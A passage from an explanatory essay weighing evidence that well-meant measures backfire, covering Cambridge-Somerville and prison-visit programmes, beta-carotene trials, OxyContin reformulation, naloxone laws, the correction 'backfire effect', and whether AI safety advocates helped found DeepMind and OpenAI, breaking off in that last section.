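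The other harms are still unconfirmed. In 2022 the team was starting to follow the men's offending into old age, but McCord's findings on alcoholism, mental illness and work rested on her own data. Cambridge-Somerville is therefore a much less secure example of backfire than Scared Straight, although it was a longer and more ambitious study.

McCord proposed two main explanations. One, for which she found some support, was that years of attention had raised the boys' expectations and later life had disappointed them. She later came to favour the other, that the boys had learned bad behaviour from each other at summer camp, because much of the harm appeared among those who had gone. But counsellors chose which boys went, and if they chose the most troubled ones, those boys might have done worse than their partners even without camp. McCord and her colleagues acknowledged this problem. The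 evidence for the camp explanation is therefore correlational, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

Research on other programmes partly supports the idea that bringing troubled teenagers together can make their behaviour worse. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, describe a study of nearly 400 after-school activities in which young people were more likely to encourage each other's bad behaviour when the activity had little structure. They also cite critics who argue that a programme can add little to the bad influences these teenagers meet every day. Many effective programmes for young offenders also work in groups, so bringing young offenders together can't always be harmful.

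### Selective anecdotes

A selective anecdote is a true story that someone tells to support a conclusion while leaving out the cases that don't. Supporters of prison visits had many such stories. A 1999 sequel to *Scared Straight* reported that 10 of 12 young people had committed no offence in the three months after their visit, again without a comparison group. In the Illinois trial, all the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys supported the programme, even though the participants had slightly more contact with police than the young people who had not visited.

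These people may all have been honest. A boy who visits a prison and then keeps out of trouble may credit the visit, since he can't see what he would have done without it. A boy whom the visit made worse can't make that comparison either, and film-makers are less likely to interview him. When the California trial produced bad results, the authorities ended the evaluation but kept the programme, which continued with testimonials from prisoners and participants.

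The film-makers behind Scared Straight presented the programme as a success, and people now cite it to show that good intentions backfire. These people have better evidence than the film-makers had, but they too chose the case for its result. Cambridge-Somerville served as a similar warning for 40 years. Such cases prove that a well-meant programme can do harm without the people involved noticing, but they don't show how often this happens, so they are weak evidence that any other programme, in crime prevention or in AI safety, has backfired.

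### How often tested programmes do harm

To estimate how often it happens, we need to count the programmes that did not backfire as well. Welsh and Rocque went through 15 systematic reviews covering 574 studies of crime prevention programmes aimed at individuals. Of the 645 effects on crime in those studies, 232 were beneficial, 391 were not statistically significant and 22 were harmful. Each harmful effect came from a different study, so about one study in 26, or 3.8%, found significant harm. The rate varied by type of programme:

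| Type of programme | Studies | Studies that found significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Prison visits | 7 | 2 |
| Boot camps | 32 | 5 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 5 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 0 |
| Early family or parent training | 55 | 0 |

None of the 20 mentoring studies found significant harm, and seven found a benefit. Someone who knew only the Cambridge-Somerville study might expect mentoring to be harmful, because that programme resembled modern mentoring.

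One in 26 is a rough guide to how suspicious we should be of a crime programme before seeing any evidence about it. Some of the 22 results are probably false alarms. If 400 of the effects were really zero, about ten would look significantly harmful by chance. Only three of the 22 studies assigned people at random, and two of those were the prison-visit trials in New Jersey and Michigan. In the other 19, the people in the programme may have been more likely to reoffend from the start.

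The count can also miss real harm. It classes five of the seven prison-visit trials as harmless because none of the five had a statistically significant result on its own, but pooling all seven shows a harmful effect. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, has "high" confidence in the review by Petrosino and colleagues but "low" confidence in the one by Welsh and Rocque.

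Missing studies add to the uncertainty. Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from government reports, dissertations and other work not published in journals, and nobody knows how many similar reports the reviewers missed. McCord argued that harmful results often go unreported, in which case the true rate among tested programmes is higher than 3.8%. Welsh and Rocque's count also leaves out Cambridge-Somerville, because none of the 15 reviews covered it. They were right not to add it afterwards, because adding a study known for finding harm would push up the rate unless they also searched for forgotten studies that found no harm.

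Unevaluated programmes are a bigger gap. They might be more harmful than the tested ones if people avoid testing programmes they suspect will do badly, or less harmful if officials mostly order evaluations of programmes that already look doubtful. Suppose researchers have tested one programme in ten. If the untested programmes do harm as often as the tested ones, the overall rate is about 4%, but if 15% of the untested programmes do harm, it is about 14%. We can't determine from the 574 studies which figure is closer to the truth.

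## Public health measures that did harm, and one still disputed

However rare harm is in general, judging whether a particular measure did harm depends on what researchers can compare. They tested beta-carotene pills in randomised trials. Researchers studied a drug company's redesign of a painkiller by comparing states where many people had misused the old version with states where few had. They studied an overdose antidote by comparing states that changed their laws on it at different times, and they still disagree about the result.

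### Beta-carotene pills for smokers

In the 1980s, beta-carotene looked like a promising way to prevent lung cancer. *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids* describes nine major studies that compared lung cancer patients with people without the disease. In all nine, people who ate more carotenoids, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene, had a lower risk. However, much of the research found a stronger link with fruit and vegetables than with the pigments themselves. People who eat plenty of vegetables also differ from other people in many ways. For example, smokers tend to eat fewer vegetables.

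Researchers in Finland tested the idea in the Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention (ATBC) Study. According to *Serum phytanic and pristanic acid levels and prostate cancer risk*, they randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 to four groups of about 7,300. One group took beta-carotene every day, one took vitamin E, one took both and one took neither. Vitamin E could not explain a difference between the men who took beta-carotene and the men who didn't, because half of the men in each category took it.

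The men took their capsules for a median of 6.1 years. *Antioxidant and Anti-Tumor Effects of Dietary Vitamins A, C, and E* reports that those on beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer and 8% more deaths from all causes; some other reviews put the increase in lung cancer at 16%. If 30 in every 1,000 such men would have developed lung cancer anyway, an 18% increase would mean about five more cases, too few for any doctor to notice among their own patients.

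An American team ran the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) with 18,314 men and women at high risk of lung cancer, mostly current or former heavy smokers, along with men who had worked with asbestos. Half took beta-carotene and vitamin A every day and half took a placebo. The team stopped the treatment 21 months early, after an average of about four years, because people taking the supplements were developing more lung cancer and dying at a higher rate. *Vitamin A and Retinoid Derivatives for Lung Cancer* gives these results:

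| Outcome in CARET | Increase with supplements | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 28% | 4% to 57% |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 46% | 7% to 100% |
| Deaths from all causes | 18% | 2% to 37% |

We can't tell from CARET alone which of the two ingredients did the harm. But the Finnish men took no vitamin A, so the two trials together point to beta-carotene. The trials are replicated controlled comparisons, the strongest grade of evidence, and the pills clearly backfired, since they were supposed to prevent lung cancer.

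The finding applies to smokers and asbestos workers, and may not apply to anyone else. In a trial of 22,071 American doctors, only 11% of whom smoked, those who took beta-carotene had slightly less lung cancer than the others. *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A*, a European food safety review, notes that only 178 of the doctors developed the disease. The result is compatible with anything from 30% less lung cancer to 20% more.

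As with the prison visits, the evidence of harm does not depend on knowing the mechanism. *Phytochemicals in Cancer Treatment and Cancer Prevention* describes a mechanism researchers have since proposed, in which large doses of beta-carotene may promote damaging chemical reactions in lungs exposed to cigarette smoke. The pills did raise beta-carotene in people's blood far above the level they would get from food, but this is still only a possible explanation. The Finnish team followed the men for 18 years after they stopped taking the pills. Most kept smoking, but those who had taken beta-carotene no longer had a higher risk of lung cancer, as we would expect if the pills had caused the increase.

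### The painkiller that became harder to crush

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pills and snorted or injected the powder to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that turned gummy when crushed. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

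Purdue switched to the new pill everywhere in the United States within days, so no state kept the old one for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead used difference-in-differences to compare states with more and less misuse of the old pill. The new pill could push people towards heroin only if they had been misusing the old one, so it should have had a larger effect in states where misuse was common.

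Suppose heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.0 per 100,000 in states with a lot of misuse, and from 1.0 to 1.8 in states with little. The increases are 2.0 and 0.8, and the difference between them, 1.2, is the estimated effect of the additional exposure. Comparing each state with its own past removes lasting differences between states, such as how many young men live there. Subtracting one group's increase from the other's removes anything that affected both equally, such as a nationwide fall in the price of heroin.

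The method assumes that without the new pill, deaths would have risen by the same amount in both groups. Nobody can check this directly, but we can check whether deaths in the two groups moved together beforehand. Alpert and colleagues ranked states by the share of people who told a national survey between 2004 and 2009 that they had misused OxyContin, which ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed almost the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states. They began to diverge in 2011, the first full year of the new pill, and the gap kept growing.

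By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The gap between Illinois and Rhode Island would therefore account for about 2.2 deaths per 100,000, which is large compared with the national rate of 3.4 in 2014.

Alpert and colleagues also estimated that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the national growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The death rate rose by 101%, and they calculated that it would have risen by 21% without the new pill. The 80% estimate is less secure than the comparison between states because it relies on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no such state existed.

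Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when the trend in national heroin deaths changed. For every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the monthly deaths before it and another to those after it, and measured how strongly the data supported a change of trend there. The best-supported month was September 2010, the month after Purdue switched to the reformulated pill. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010.

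### Could something else have caused the rise in heroin deaths?

Heroin had been getting cheaper for decades. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites an estimate that a gram of pure heroin cost $1,368 in 1993 and $688 in 2008, adjusted for inflation. But a slow decline can't easily explain a sudden turn in one month. Evans and colleagues calculated that the small price drop between 2010 and 2012 could explain the rise in deaths only if each 1% fall in price increased demand by more than 15%. Alpert and colleagues found that prices did not fall more in states with more OxyContin misuse.

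Cheap heroin was still part of the cause, because people could not have switched to a drug they couldn't find or afford. Evans and colleagues found the largest increase in heroin deaths in states that had both high oxycodone use and an established heroin market before 2010. Under the NESS test, both the new pill and the available heroin count as causes.

Limits on prescribing are a more serious rival explanation, because several states introduced them around the same time. Many states set up databases that let doctors see what other doctors had already prescribed to a patient. But heroin death rates were very similar in states that had these databases before 2010 and states that added them later, and the databases spread gradually over many years.

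Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, is harder to dismiss as a cause of the rise in heroin deaths. A quarter of all oxycodone shipments went to Florida in 2009, and people drove there from as far away as Ohio to buy pills. Most of the new rules took effect in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise. But in states whose residents probably used the clinics, heroin deaths seem to have accelerated again that October. Evans and colleagues estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in those states up to 2014.

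This may help to explain a contrary result from West Virginia. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, found that the shift from prescription drugs to heroin and fentanyl in the state's overdose deaths fitted a general decline in opioid shipments, which began in late 2011, better than it fitted the introduction of the new OxyContin. Most of the opioid tablets shipped there had never been OxyContin, and Florida's clinics probably also supplied the state. A result from one state is weak evidence about the national pattern, and when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia, their estimate fell only from 2.5 to 2.2.

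Alpert and colleagues also tested other explanations. If a general crackdown on painkillers had caused the deaths, they should have increased most where misuse of painkillers in general was most common, but only OxyContin misuse predicted the increase. If drug use had been growing for some broader reason, cocaine deaths should have risen in the same places, but there was little sign of this.

### Did the new pill increase deaths overall?

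The rise in heroin deaths does not by itself show that the new pill did more harm than good, since the pill may have prevented other deaths. Neither team found a clear change in total overdose deaths in the first few years. Evans and colleagues concluded that every prevented opioid death "was replaced with a heroin death", but their data are consistent with this and do not establish it. The estimates from Alpert and colleagues suggest an increase in total deaths but are too imprecise to confirm one. On this evidence, the new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin but probably failed to reduce overdose deaths.

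The average also combines states with different trends. After 2010, total deaths from opioids and heroin grew more slowly in states with high oxycodone use but little heroin, and slightly faster in states where both were common, so the same pill may have prevented deaths in some states and caused them in others.

In the long term, the reformulation could reduce or increase deaths. A pill that is harder to misuse might stop some people from ever becoming addicted, and Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that this could eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year. But Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the change also helped illegal drug markets grow. Over the longer period, overdose deaths of all kinds rose more in states with more OxyContin misuse before the change, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of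 OxyContin Reformulation*.

If that is right, the new pill backfired, but this conclusion is less certain than the finding about heroin. Powell and Pacula also worked on the earlier study and again compared states by their past misuse, so this is not an independent replication. Over a longer period, there is also more chance that something else caused the differences between those states. For example, the powerful opioid fentanyl began to spread widely in 2013, and it may have reached some states sooner for reasons unrelated to OxyContin.

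### Naloxone and riskier drug use

Naloxone can revive someone who has overdosed on opioids. During the 2010s, American states made it easier to get, for example by letting pharmacies sell it without an individual prescription. The economists Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) argued in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* that easier access might have encouraged people to take more risks. Moral hazard means doing more of something because it has become less dangerous. Doleac gave CNN (2018) the classic example of drivers who become more reckless when they wear seat belts.

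States passed their laws at different times, so Doleac and Mukherjee could compare changes in states that had just passed one with changes in states that had not. They found more thefts involving opioids and 15% more opioid-related emergency room visits. Deaths did not fall overall, and in the Midwest they rose by 14%. They argued that each overdose had become less deadly, but people took enough extra risks to cancel the benefit.

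Even these results would mean only that the laws failed to reduce deaths nationally; the Midwest figure alone shows them backfiring by increasing deaths. The additional emergency visits are ambiguous, because a person whom naloxone saves may overdose again, which could raise visits without anyone taking greater risks. Doleac and Mukherjee listed this explanation separately from increased recklessness.

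Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, objected to CNBC (2018) that the study assumed people could easily get naloxone as soon as a law passed, when they could not. Later evidence supports her. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) reports that in states that passed laws after Narcan, a naloxone nasal spray, came on the market, insurance claims for naloxone climbed gradually over the following two years. If emergency visits jump before many people have the drug, the drug is unlikely to be the cause.

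Mother Jones' *A new study says naloxone might cause more opioid deaths. I'm skeptical* (2018) objected that the Midwest chart had only 12 points, which varied so much that the trend lines drawn through them meant nothing. To the writer, emergency visits seemed to rise steadily throughout. Judging a chart by eye can't replace a statistical test, but the objection is a fair warning about a regional result based on so little data.

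Fentanyl makes the comparison harder. Doleac and Mukherjee found tentative signs that naloxone access laws had increased its use, but it may also have reached some states for other reasons at about the time they changed their laws. Legislators had most reason to act when overdoses were already climbing, so a state could easily see more emergencies after passing a law that had no effect. Health Affairs' *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018) warned that confounding factors, meaning other causes that coincide with the one under study, could have seriously biased the results.

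Doleac and Mukherjee kept their main findings when they published the final version in 2022. *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* reports "no net measurable reduction" in deaths, but says naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" and suggests it may need to be combined with other measures.

Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, found that they had used the wrong dates for some of the laws and that their statistical tests were invalid. After correcting these errors and adding a further comparison to the usual two, Alexeev found that the laws did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that 15 states had gaps in their hospital records and that Alexeev could not reproduce the results on crime. Filter supports wider access to naloxone,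 but anyone with the data can check the errors it lists.

The claim that these laws encouraged riskier drug use now has little support. Researchers still disagree about whether the laws saved lives, partly because they classify the laws differently and study different years. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, mentions one study that linked the laws to 14% fewer overdose deaths and found no increase in opioid use.

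### Why the naloxone claim is weaker

Researchers in the beta-carotene trials randomly assigned who took the pills. Purdue changed the OxyContin pill on the same date everywhere, and a state's exposure to the change depended on how many people there had misused the drug years earlier. Neither the date nor the earlier misuse had much to do with where heroin deaths were about to rise. State legislators, however, chose when to pass naloxone laws partly in response to the overdose crisis. Many AI safety measures have the same weakness as evidence, because people tend to propose them when AI already seems to be getting more dangerous.

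Other teams have also studied the same measures. Two trials in different countries found that beta-carotene did harm. Two teams using different methods found that the new OxyContin led to more heroin deaths, although they relied on many of the same death records. Alexeev re-examined the naloxone laws and did not find the reported increase in emergency admissions.

The OxyContin researchers could also correctly predict which states would suffer most. Moral hazard doesn't obviously explain why naloxone would have been deadlier in the Midwest than elsewhere. If moral hazard is the cause, emergency visits should rise most where the most naloxone reached drug users, and overdoses from cocaine alone, which naloxone can't reverse, should not rise. Researchers could test both predictions with pharmacy and hospital records.

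## The claim that correcting false beliefs strengthens them

The backfire claim about corrections is much more famous than the one about naloxone. It holds that telling people that something they believe is false can make them believe it more strongly. The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010) named this the "backfire effect" in *When Corrections Fail*, and for several years many journalists and academics treated it as an established fact. The claim weakened when other researchers ran similar experiments on far more people, whereas the naloxone claim weakened when another researcher rechecked the original data.

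### The original experiments

In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. It quoted him on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which might suggest that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which had found that just before the 2003 invasion Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons and no active programme to make them.

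All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had an active programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam "was able to hide or destroy these weapons". Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who had read the correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who had not. The correction seemed to work among the other 97 students, where 13% of those who had read it agreed, compared with 22% of those who had not.

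Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students in spring 2006. One article quoted Bush as saying that his tax cuts had helped to raise government revenue, and the correction explained that revenue had fallen sharply. Among 60 conservatives, 36% believed the claim without the correction and 67% with it. A correction to the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research did not change liberals' minds or backfire. Another experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, found no significant effect.

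Within months, they also repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler article and question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. So corrections backfired in two of five experiments, and the best-known backfire did not recur.

The wording of the 2005 question may have contributed to that result. A conservative who had just read that Iraq had no weapons might have become more inclined to believe that Saddam hid or destroyed them, because that would explain why nobody had found any. Nyhan and Reifler counted this belief as false because the best evidence contradicted it, but other researchers had treated it as an interpretation of the fact that no weapons turned up. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledged that the simpler wording in 2006 might have left less room for such reasoning.

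The researchers' explanation was that people argue against unwelcome information in their heads and can end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with. The experiments did not test this explanation, because they measured what people believed after reading the article, not whether they had argued with it.

### Much larger tests

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, expected to find backfire among both liberals and conservatives, and wanted to know which issues would trigger it. They chose controversial statements by well-known politicians and showed some participants a correction. They told Poynter (2016) that in an early version of the study, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, a correction backfired on only one issue, which was again Iraqi weapons. The effect disappeared when they asked a simpler question. The final version covered 52 issues and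 more than 10,100 people in five experiments, and reported that no correction triggered backfire.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested whether evidence against people's political opinions makes those opinions stronger. They ran three experiments, for which *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives two slightly corrected participant counts:

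| Topic | Participants | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122 | Graphs from an invented study for or against it, or no evidence |
| Minimum wage | 1,169 | Videos for or against raising it, or videos on neutral topics |
| Death penalty | 686 | Invented studies finding that it reduced crime, increased crime or had no clear effect |

The gun control experiment took place less than three weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings were strong. Evidence against gun control nevertheless reduced support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them. Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how evidence affected people with different prior views. In 23, people moved in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 of the 24 were statistically significant.

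These are averages, so they don't rule out that some people moved away from the evidence. If 70 of every 100 people moved one point towards the evidence and 30 moved one point away, the average would still move towards it. But people's answers would usually become more spread out. Guess and Coppock saw no sign of this for gun control and little for the death penalty. Some of the minimum wage videos did spread answers out, but this could also happen if everyone moved in the expected direction and some moved further than others.

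### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

Suppose we ask someone to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they believe a false statement, and on any given day they are equally likely to answer 1, 3 or 5. If we ask on two different days without correcting them, the second answer is at least two points higher than the first in three of the nine equally likely pairs. If we had corrected them in between, we might have concluded that the correction backfired.

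Now suppose a correction works and lowers every possible second answer by one point, to 0, 2 or 4. One pair in nine still shows a rise of at least two points. The risk is smaller if the person's answers vary less:

| Possible answers before the correction | Chance of a two-point rise without a correction | Chance of a two-point rise after a correction that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 33% | 11% |
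| 2, 3 or 4 | 11% | 0% |

People who give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time, an effect called regression to the mean. In the first row, people who first answer 1 give an average second answer of 3 without a correction, or 2 with one that works. Researchers who look only at people with low first answers could therefore find an average increase even though the correction reduced belief.

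Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested whether correcting false beliefs strengthens them in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated 21 false statements and rated them again three weeks later. One group read a correction after each first rating, and the other did not. In the first experiment, belief in a statement rose by at least two points in about 13% of cases with a correction and 24% without one. The second experiment, which assigned people to the groups at random, gave similar results. A researcher who looked only at the corrected group could have concluded that the correction had backfired in that 13% of cases.

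Apparent backfire was greatest for the statements that people answered least consistently. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured consistency in the group that read no corrections, and it accounted for 37% of the variation in apparent backfire between statements in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Corrections seemed to backfire no more often when people considered the statement important or already believed it strongly. This counts against the theory that people become more convinced in order to defend their political identity.

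One correction appeared to backfire in the second experiment. It concerned the claim that Marmite, a British yeast extract, is mainly made of meat. Three weeks after reading the correction, people believed the claim slightly more than the other group had when they first saw it. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing 21 statements.

Regression to the mean can't explain the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler questioned each student only once and compared two randomly assigned groups. Noise may still have contributed, since they measured belief with a single question and had only 33 conservatives. The observed gap was 32 percentage points (32% versus 64%), but a rough calculation suggests that the true gap could have been anything from almost zero to about 65 points. If four or five of the conservatives who read the correction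 had answered differently, there would have been no gap.

### Nyhan's reassessment and recent evidence

Nyhan later worked with Reifler, Wood and Porter on a study that tested a correction of a claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs among both Trump's supporters and his opponents. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) concluded that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice". He added that the original study had not shown that all corrections backfire, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last.

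A 2023 meta-analysis of 75 studies concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were "on average, not successful". The psychologist Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, and Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined two different things.

Suppose people's average belief in a claim is 30 out of 100 if they have never seen a false report about it, 70 after they read the report and 50 after they read a correction. The correction reduced belief by 20 points, and 20 points of the report's effect remain. The meta-analysis counted the reduction as positive and the remaining effect as negative, so on this scale the two would average zero, although the correction removed half of the false report's effect.

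Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their meta-analysis's method in a reply to Butler and colleagues. They aimed to measure whether corrections eliminated false beliefs, and few studies reported both effects. They wrote that a negative average would signal backfire, but the correction in our example would have backfired only if belief had risen above 70. If it had reduced belief only from 70 to 60, the average would still be negative even though the correction had helped.

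Both sides agree that corrections reduce belief in scientific misinformation. Chan and Albarracin estimate the reduction at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. With an effect of this size, the average person who read a correction would believe the false claim less strongly than about 65% of people who did not read one. The true effect may be smaller, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail.

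Short corrections by ordinary social media users have smaller effects. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In Brazil and India, the corrections slightly reduced belief in the misinformation, often by too little to be statistically significant. The effects were even smaller in the United Kingdom.

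### What remains of the claim

Corrections often have no lasting effect. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose immediately but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Nyhan argues that people forget corrections while politicians and media on their own side keep repeating the false claim.

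People may also accept a correction without changing their political views. Wood and Porter found no difference in policy preferences between people who read corrections and those who did not. According to Nyhan, people sometimes accept a fact but interpret it to suit their side, for example by changing whom they blame.

Some corrections may backfire. Guess and Coppock mention two studies, both involving Nyhan and Reifler, in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. Two studies are better evidence than a single surprising result, although replication by an independent team would make the finding more convincing. The tone of an argument may matter too. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an experiment that used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against the political positions participants cared about most.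 Participants' views became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

Corrections may also make people doubt things that are true. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to counter health misinformation, cites research in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news about misinformation made people more suspicious of all information. Someone who stops believing one false story and two true ones may end up worse informed, even though the correction worked. Studies that measure only belief in the corrected claim would not detect this.

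### Why so many people believed it

The finding was surprising and seemed to matter a great deal for democracy. Wood told Poynter that such a "hugely provocative claim" drew him and Porter to the subject. By late 2016, publications had cited the original study 462 times. The academic paper *Nudges in a post-truth world* stated that the backfire effect "has been documented many times".

The psychological explanation was also plausible, since most people have argued with someone who seemed to become more stubborn with every fact. In a 1979 study, students on both sides of the death penalty debate read the same mixed evidence and reported that their views had become stronger. Guess and Coppock adapted the 1979 materials for their own death penalty experiment, compared randomly assigned groups and found no such effect.

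Some researchers thought that corrections could also backfire by repeating the false claim, which would make it more familiar and so more believable. *Misinformation and Fact checking*, a guide to correcting false claims, listed repetition among the things likely to strengthen false beliefs. The most commonly cited evidence was an unpublished study of a leaflet listing myths and facts about vaccines. Later studies failed to reproduce the effect, according to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*.

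Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly assigned groups, so their evidence was much stronger than a selective anecdote, but backfire appeared only in small subgroups. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, every study that has found people becoming more convinced because a correction challenged their worldview has found this only in small subgroups, which differ from study to study. Researchers who can divide people by party, ideology or interest in an issue have more chances of finding a group whose false belief grew stronger. Nyhan and Reifler called for further tests with people other than students, but Wood and Porter did not present theirs until six years later.

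Backfire also seemed to explain why false beliefs were so common. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But people would also keep a false belief if they never saw the correction. Fact-checkers examined some articles on untrustworthy websites, but only 3% of the people who read one of these articles before the 2016 election also read the fact-check.

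## Safety advocates and the founding of leading AI companies

Researchers could test corrections on thousands of people, but DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded only once. To find out whether safety advocates helped bring about these companies, we have to trace the events in each case from the advocates' warnings to the company's founding and apply the four tests of process tracing.

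Critics often fail to separate three claims: that worry about AI motivated the founders, that their companies would otherwise have started later or not at all, and that the world is more dangerous as a result. Emails from the time can show what motivated the founders. They are weaker evidence about who would have started similar companies in their place, and they cannot settle whether AI is now more dangerous.

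### DeepMind's founders and Peter Thiel

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Yudkowsky could have influenced them by interesting them in AGI or by helping them find money.

If Yudkowsky's warnings had drawn Legg into the field, Legg's interest should date from when he came across them. In the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told Dwarkesh Patel that he formed his beliefs around 2001, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. According to TIME, he took his own forecast of human-level AI seriously enough to return to university, where he started a PhD in 2003.

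In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, the journalist Keach Hagey credits Yudkowsky with inspiring DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, though Legg may well have had other influences. Hagey also writes that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, and only later became a pessimist. If he inspired anyone at DeepMind during that early period, he did so as an enthusiast, so the episode provides little evidence about the effect of warnings.

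The evidence about funding is better. *Book Review*, a Substack piece on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the conference. Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Blockworks reports that Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010.

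Yudkowsky's introduction was essential only if Thiel's money was hard to replace and Hassabis had no other way to reach Thiel. The money does look hard to replace. Founders with several interested investors rarely sell nearly half of a company for $2.3 million, and Hassabis recalls that the venture capitalists who heard his pitch in 2010 were "quite confused", according to McDowell (2026). But Hassabis could probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky, given how determined he was. Business Insider reports that he spent a year preparing for their meeting and, knowing that Thiel was a keen chess player, caught his interest at a party by talking about bishops and knights.

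A rival explanation is that AI was about to attract investors anyway. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin in ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify objects in photographs. Legg says that ImageNet was very influential in attracting investment, and that DeepMind had no part in it. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, says that Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in 2014, after Facebook had offered more. A similar team could have raised money much more easily two or three years later, if its members had not taken other jobs by then. This fits Torres's milder claim, that DeepMind might not have started "when it did", much better than the claim that there would have been no race.

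Tallinn's investment, which Torres also cites, can't have helped start DeepMind because he joined only in later funding rounds. He ended up with about 1% of the company.

### What Musk and Altman knew before OpenAI

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine much smarter than people could escape human control. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August. In January 2015 he attended a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and afterwards gave its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million for safety research. The following month Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he also recommended Bostrom's book.

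Both men had come across the warnings before they started OpenAI, so the claim passes a hoop test. But Musk was already worried before *Superintelligence* appeared. He had tried to buy DeepMind months earlier, in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Musk's donation is clear evidence of the conference's influence, but it paid for research and did not start a company.

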